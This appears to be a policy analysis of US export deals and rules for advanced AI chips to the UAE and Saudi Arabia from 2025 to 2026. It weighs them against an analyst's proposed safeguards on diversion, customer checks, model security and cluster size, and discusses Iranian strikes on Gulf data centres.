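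Much of their disagreement with Egan is about whether chips or electricity are scarcer. She thinks American data centres will run short of power. If so, some of the chips sent to Abu Dhabi would otherwise have sat unused for lack of a grid connection, and exporting them increases the compute American companies can use. If chips are scarcer, each one exported is a loss to the United States.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called the worries about energy overblown. They wanted faster permits in the United States and, failing that, data centres in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* also treats the supply of advanced American chips as essentially fixed, and argues that the big technology companies can afford to buy them all.

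Events since then have strengthened the case against the Gulf. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took an average of about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, compared with two years in the United States. Speed is a large part of the Gulf's appeal in Egan's report, but on this measure the UAE was only about two months faster. The advantage may be greater for gigawatt sites, or when compared with places like Virginia, where the wait for a grid connection is long.

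In 2026, Iran responded to American and Israeli strikes by attacking the Gulf monarchies, and its drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July. Just Security estimates that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year.

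In her report, Egan praises Australia as safe from most physical threats but doesn't weigh the risk of an attack on the Gulf. By June 2026, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) were arguing in *The Compute Coalition* for building AI infrastructure in democracies instead.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy didn't oppose every sale, though. In their article of 8 May 2025, they were willing to let American companies build some data centres with G42, but wanted to keep Emirati companies a generation behind the best models. Their assessment of the deals eight days later included the kind of numbers that Egan's proposal lacks. They considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk, but thought that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres.

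They warned that a single company with more than a million chips by 2027, roughly what G42 reportedly expected, could have enough for the world's largest training cluster. They preferred to divide the chips among several companies, which would make it harder for a government to seize and combine them.

Objections in Congress came from both parties. Eight Democratic senators, led by Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, asked Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to reconsider the deals. In their letter, included in *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are the ‘Art Of The Steal’*, they wrote that American start-ups would have to wait longer for scarce chips and that China's military could gain access to Gulf data centres. They also alleged that Trump himself was the main beneficiary, because Saudi and Emirati funds had bought his family's cryptocurrencies. The senators wrongly treated the deals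 as having already approved the sale of millions of chips, but their complaint that nobody had set out clear protections was fair.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, was milder. "Deals like this require scrutiny and verifiable guardrails," he wrote. His position is close to Egan's, though neither he nor the senators were responding to her.

The administration argued that the United States would win by getting other countries to build on its technology. The Oman Observer quoted Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying, "We want American AI to spread." CFR explains the reasoning that Chinese chipmakers may never sell enough to catch up if American companies hold most of the world market. A National Security Council spokesman told Axios that leading the world in AI and keeping the technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive" goals.

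Egan accepts that in principle, and like the administration, she wants the United States to be the world's preferred supplier. But she objects that the White House announced enormous numbers before anyone had published the terms. She is more willing than Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy to treat the Gulf as a long-term partner, but like them, she wants the largest clusters located outside the region.

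Her tone changed between May and July 2025. The deals had worried her in the interview, but the report calls them "decisive action" and recommends that Washington "continue to partner" with both countries. CNAS (2025) presented the report as building on the deals and on the administration's AI Action Plan, released that month.

Egan's position changed less than her tone. She had already said in May that exports should happen, and the report keeps her safeguards. But the report makes enforcement sound more achievable than she did in May, treating it largely as a matter of giving BIS more staff and better technology. The security arrangements for the UAE deal still weren't public when the report came out.

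## How the deals measured up, from May 2025 to December 2026

Washington changed the terms of the Gulf deals three times after May 2025. It issued licences in November 2025, a rule for the UAE in July 2026 and a rule on rented computing power in November 2026. The UAE and Saudi Arabia seemed to face much the same terms until the July rule. Since then, the UAE has had much easier access to chips.

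The table compares the published terms with Egan's four safeguards. "Unpublished" means officials attached conditions but didn't release them, so they may or may not include the safeguard. "None" means the published rules don't require the safeguard, although a private agreement still could. "Approved UAE buyers" are those the July 2026 rule allows to buy AI chips without a licence.

| Safeguard | Licences for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Approved UAE buyers, December 2026 | Saudi buyers, December 2026 |
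|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips in the country | Unpublished | Limits on resale and re-export, but no location checks | Licence needed, conditions unpublished |
| Knowing who rents them | Unpublished | Licence needed to rent large amounts to Chinese companies | Same rule, plus any licence conditions |
| Protecting models from theft | Unpublished | None | Licence needed, conditions unpublished |
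| Keeping the largest clusters at home | 35,000 chips each | None | Officials can set a limit in each licence |

### May 2025: promises without details

When Trump announced the deals, nobody outside the two governments could check whether they met any of the safeguards. The UAE promised to prevent diversion, but no details were published, and any conditions on the Saudi deals would be set only when the licences were issued.

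The best protection in the UAE plan was that American companies would run most of the Abu Dhabi campus, because an American operator can vet its customers and guard its own models. OpenAI, for example, was to be the main tenant and co-operator of the first phase, Stargate UAE, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. This protection did not cover the fifth of the chips reportedly meant for G42.

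### November 2025: small licences, secret conditions

G42 had to wait for its share of the chips. In October 2025, the Trump administration reportedly left it out of a deal to export Nvidia chips to a limited set of companies. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

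On 19 November, the Commerce Department licensed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Just Security estimates that this is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. 100 megawatts is 2 percent of the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year in earlier talks, and its licence covered about a third of one year's request. Humain had announced 600,000 chips over three years, and its licence covered about 6 percent of them.

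The licences therefore came close to meeting Egan's fourth safeguard, at least for the time being. If each chip equals three to five H100s, as the reported figures for the UAE deal imply, each company could buy the equivalent of 105,000 to 175,000 H100s. That is well below the 400,000 over two years that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought would put a Gulf company on track for a frontier-scale data centre.

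But security may not have been the reason for the low number. Just Security reported that the department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Egan had objected to linking chips and trade in this way.

Deliveries were slower still. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. By July 2026, eight months after it got its licence, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size.

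The Commerce Department said both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it didn't publish those requirements. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. This could mean officials were still settling the details when they announced the approvals, or only that they were explaining the requirements to the companies.

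Later accounts give some clues about the conditions. According to Just Security, export licences had limited China's ability to use data centres in the UAE remotely. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), mentions American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion in earlier approvals for UAE companies. If both are right, the US government imposed some version of Egan's first three safeguards in the UAE. Neither account quotes a licence, so it is unclear how strict the terms were or whether Humain's were the same.

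G42 was more open about its side of the deal. It said a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips and had approval under BIS guidelines. After talks in March 2026, the State Department acknowledged G42's progress in building the system and described the system as already operational. The department also promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

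The State Department's praise is better evidence than G42's word alone, since the US government had presumably seen the system. But outsiders still can't tell from it how often inspectors count the chips or who checks the customers. The Middle East Institute (2026) saw the November approvals as a regulatory precedent. Because the terms were secret, the next country seeking chips would have had trouble working out what the precedent required.

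### July 2026: the UAE no longer needs a licence

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, an export category that includes America's traditional allies in Europe and Asia. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE still generally need licences, and are exempt only when the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, Supplement No. 8.

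The list has three parts. The first covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. The second covers G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. The third covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The rule doesn't limit how many chips these buyers can get. It also doesn't require them to report where the chips are, check who rents them or protect the models that run on them. According to the rule, BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, which might help with inspections. But the rule doesn't give that officer the right to enter data centres.

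Just Security concludes that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips, build some of the world's largest data centres and host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. This seems right for new purchases by approved buyers, because the conditions came with licences, which these buyers don't need. The rule doesn't address whether the old conditions still apply to chips G42 had already received.

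The UAE also appears to have made no new security commitments in return, according to the same article. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support in the war with Iran. BIS also says the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments with spending on data centres in the United States. That spending might help keep more compute there, but the rule doesn't make chip sales conditional on it.

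Washington still kept some controls. An Emirati company outside the list needs a licence even to buy chips from G42. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, also needs one, although BIS said it intended to review applications involving MGX favourably. Approved buyers remain subject to Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts exports for dangerous uses and to blacklisted users. These controls make it illegal to pass chips on to China, but they don't provide a way to detect such transfers.

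The approvals for G42 and Core42 also expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two firms haven't become "U.S. companies" by then, they have to apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define that term. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be mostly owned by American investors, which would give Washington more oversight. But the wording might allow the company to register in the United States while Sheikh Tahnoon keeps control.

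The deadline gives officials a chance to ask for stronger terms, but by then G42 will have had 270 days to order as many chips as Nvidia will sell it.

The Commerce Secretary also has just 30 days to decide on a request to add a company, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule doesn't require consulting the Pentagon, where some officials had distrusted G42.

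Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of the G42 company Core42, rejected critical commentary on the decision as "inaccurate", and Core42 argued that the change would strengthen AI security, The National reported (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards". It may well do so, because it has already built the compliance system and needs American goodwill to stay on the list. But Egan wanted safeguards that the US government enforces, and after July 2026 much of the security at G42's own data centres depended on the company's choice or on unpublished agreements.

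None of this applied to Saudi Arabia. The kingdom stayed in the group of countries, listed by the law firm King & Spalding in early 2025, whose buyers need a licence for advanced chips. Washington could therefore still cap Humain's purchases and attach conditions to each batch. On paper, the rules for Saudi Arabia ended up closer to Egan's proposal than those for the UAE, even though she had written much less about what Saudi Arabia should have to do.

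That difference may not last. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar treatment, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template.

### November 2026: a rule on Chinese customers

Until late 2026, a data centre abroad could generally rent American chips to a Chinese company without breaking US export rules. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A licence for a particular shipment could forbid such rentals, but the UAE's approved buyers no longer needed licences.

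BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia over the alleged rerouting of its most advanced chips to China. The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of these companies also count. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

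Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. If an operator links several data centres to work as one, their combined computing power counts towards the threshold.

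The limit is low, because a three-month training run on 750 H100s would use about a fortieth of the AI Diffusion Framework's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The new rule also covers running finished models, which Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme did not.

The Dubai shell company's 32,000 rented H100s would be more than forty times the permitted amount. Its local headquarters and majority owner wouldn't exempt it, because the rule covers indirect access and computing done "for" a Chinese company. The data centre also has to check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so the Hong Kong firm's 20 percent stake would matter even though it is below Egan and Heim's ownership threshold.

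The data centre's operator would still have to find out who was behind the company, and the developer could split the work among several unlinked sites.

#### Does the rule bind the Gulf?

The rule appears to bind the approved UAE companies, because it applies to data centres "wherever located" and BIS placed it in Part 744. Under the July rule, approval under Supplement No. 8 doesn't override Part 744. G42 can therefore buy chips without a licence for its ordinary business, but needs one to supply a Chinese company above the threshold. The same applies to Amazon or Microsoft in Abu Dhabi.

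Saudi data centres are subject to both the new rule and the older licence requirement for the chips. A Saudi operator's licence might also ban Chinese customers, but its terms have not been published.

The rule also covers chips already in the Gulf. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it receives its chips, it must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Commerce Department also threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. That could be serious for the UAE, which had gained its new status only four months earlier.

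The department will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban Chinese customers outright. Its effect will depend on how many applications officials approve and whether they can detect companies that never apply. By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for only about two weeks.

This rule is the closest Washington has come to Egan's proposal for customer checks, though there is no sign that she caused it. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and describes it as a response to advances in cloud computing. Egan doesn't appear to have commented publicly on this rule, the November 2025 licences or the July 2026 rule.

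The new rule also departed from Egan's proposal by formally rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Framework, which she had called a baseline, including its export controls on model weights. BIS had never enforced the Framework, so the practical change was small, but the rescission left even less published law on how a Gulf data centre should protect an American model.

#### The gaps that remain

Elizabeth Dent, a Gulf specialist, thinks American AI technology is now most exposed in that region. In The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026), she argues that the November rule closes important gaps but leaves significant loopholes there. China might gain access without acquiring a restricted chip, through contractors, cloud customers, or Chinese hardware and software connected to American systems. This could happen through a trusted partner, with or without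 that partner's knowledge.

Customer checks address only part of this. A Chinese contractor who repairs a data centre's cooling system isn't renting compute, so the November rule wouldn't cover the visit. The Framework's rules on vetting staff and escorting visitors might have helped, but no published rule now requires them in the Gulf.

Dent doesn't think G42's assurances are enough. She wants Washington to be able to independently verify the company's operations, ownership and partnerships. She is also concerned that Saudi Arabia wants to control every layer of its AI systems while still working with both American and Chinese technology companies. This makes it harder for the kingdom to show that its data centres are safe from unauthorized access.

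Egan's argument about G42 is persuasive because nobody outside the two governments and the companies can see how well the Regulated Technology Environment works. American officials may already do most of the checking she wants, under secret terms. If so, the UAE is safer than the public record suggests, but the July rule removed the licence that would have been the obvious way to insist on those terms.

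### The attacks on data centres

Iran's attacks on data centres in Bahrain and the UAE have done the most physical damage so far. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate UAE site in a video, and in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, missiles again hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain, according to Just Security. Satellite images suggested that work on Stargate was continuing, though the war had almost certainly slowed it.

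Before the attacks, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had warned in *If Compute is the New Oil* that Iran and its allies could target data centres, as they had targeted oil facilities. They pointed to the 2019 drone strikes on two Saudi oil plants, which disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production.

Egan's physical security standards didn't cover missile attacks. The Framework's guards, alarms and windowless rooms offer little protection against them. A data-centre company can't provide air defence by itself, and Egan didn't propose that either government should, though "physical" security could be read broadly enough to include it.

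Another of Egan's safeguards, keeping the largest clusters in the United States and its closest allies, would have helped because an attack on the Gulf would then destroy less of the computing power that American developers depend on.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made Gulf data centres serve its military as well as civilian customers. If that is why Iran chose them, American operators may make a site more likely to be attacked, even though they also make it safer from Chinese theft.

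An attack also makes smuggling harder to detect. After a strike, an operator could report missing chips as destroyed, and an inspector might have only rubble to check against the records. Location verification couldn't distinguish burned chips from stolen ones, because both stop responding to location checks.
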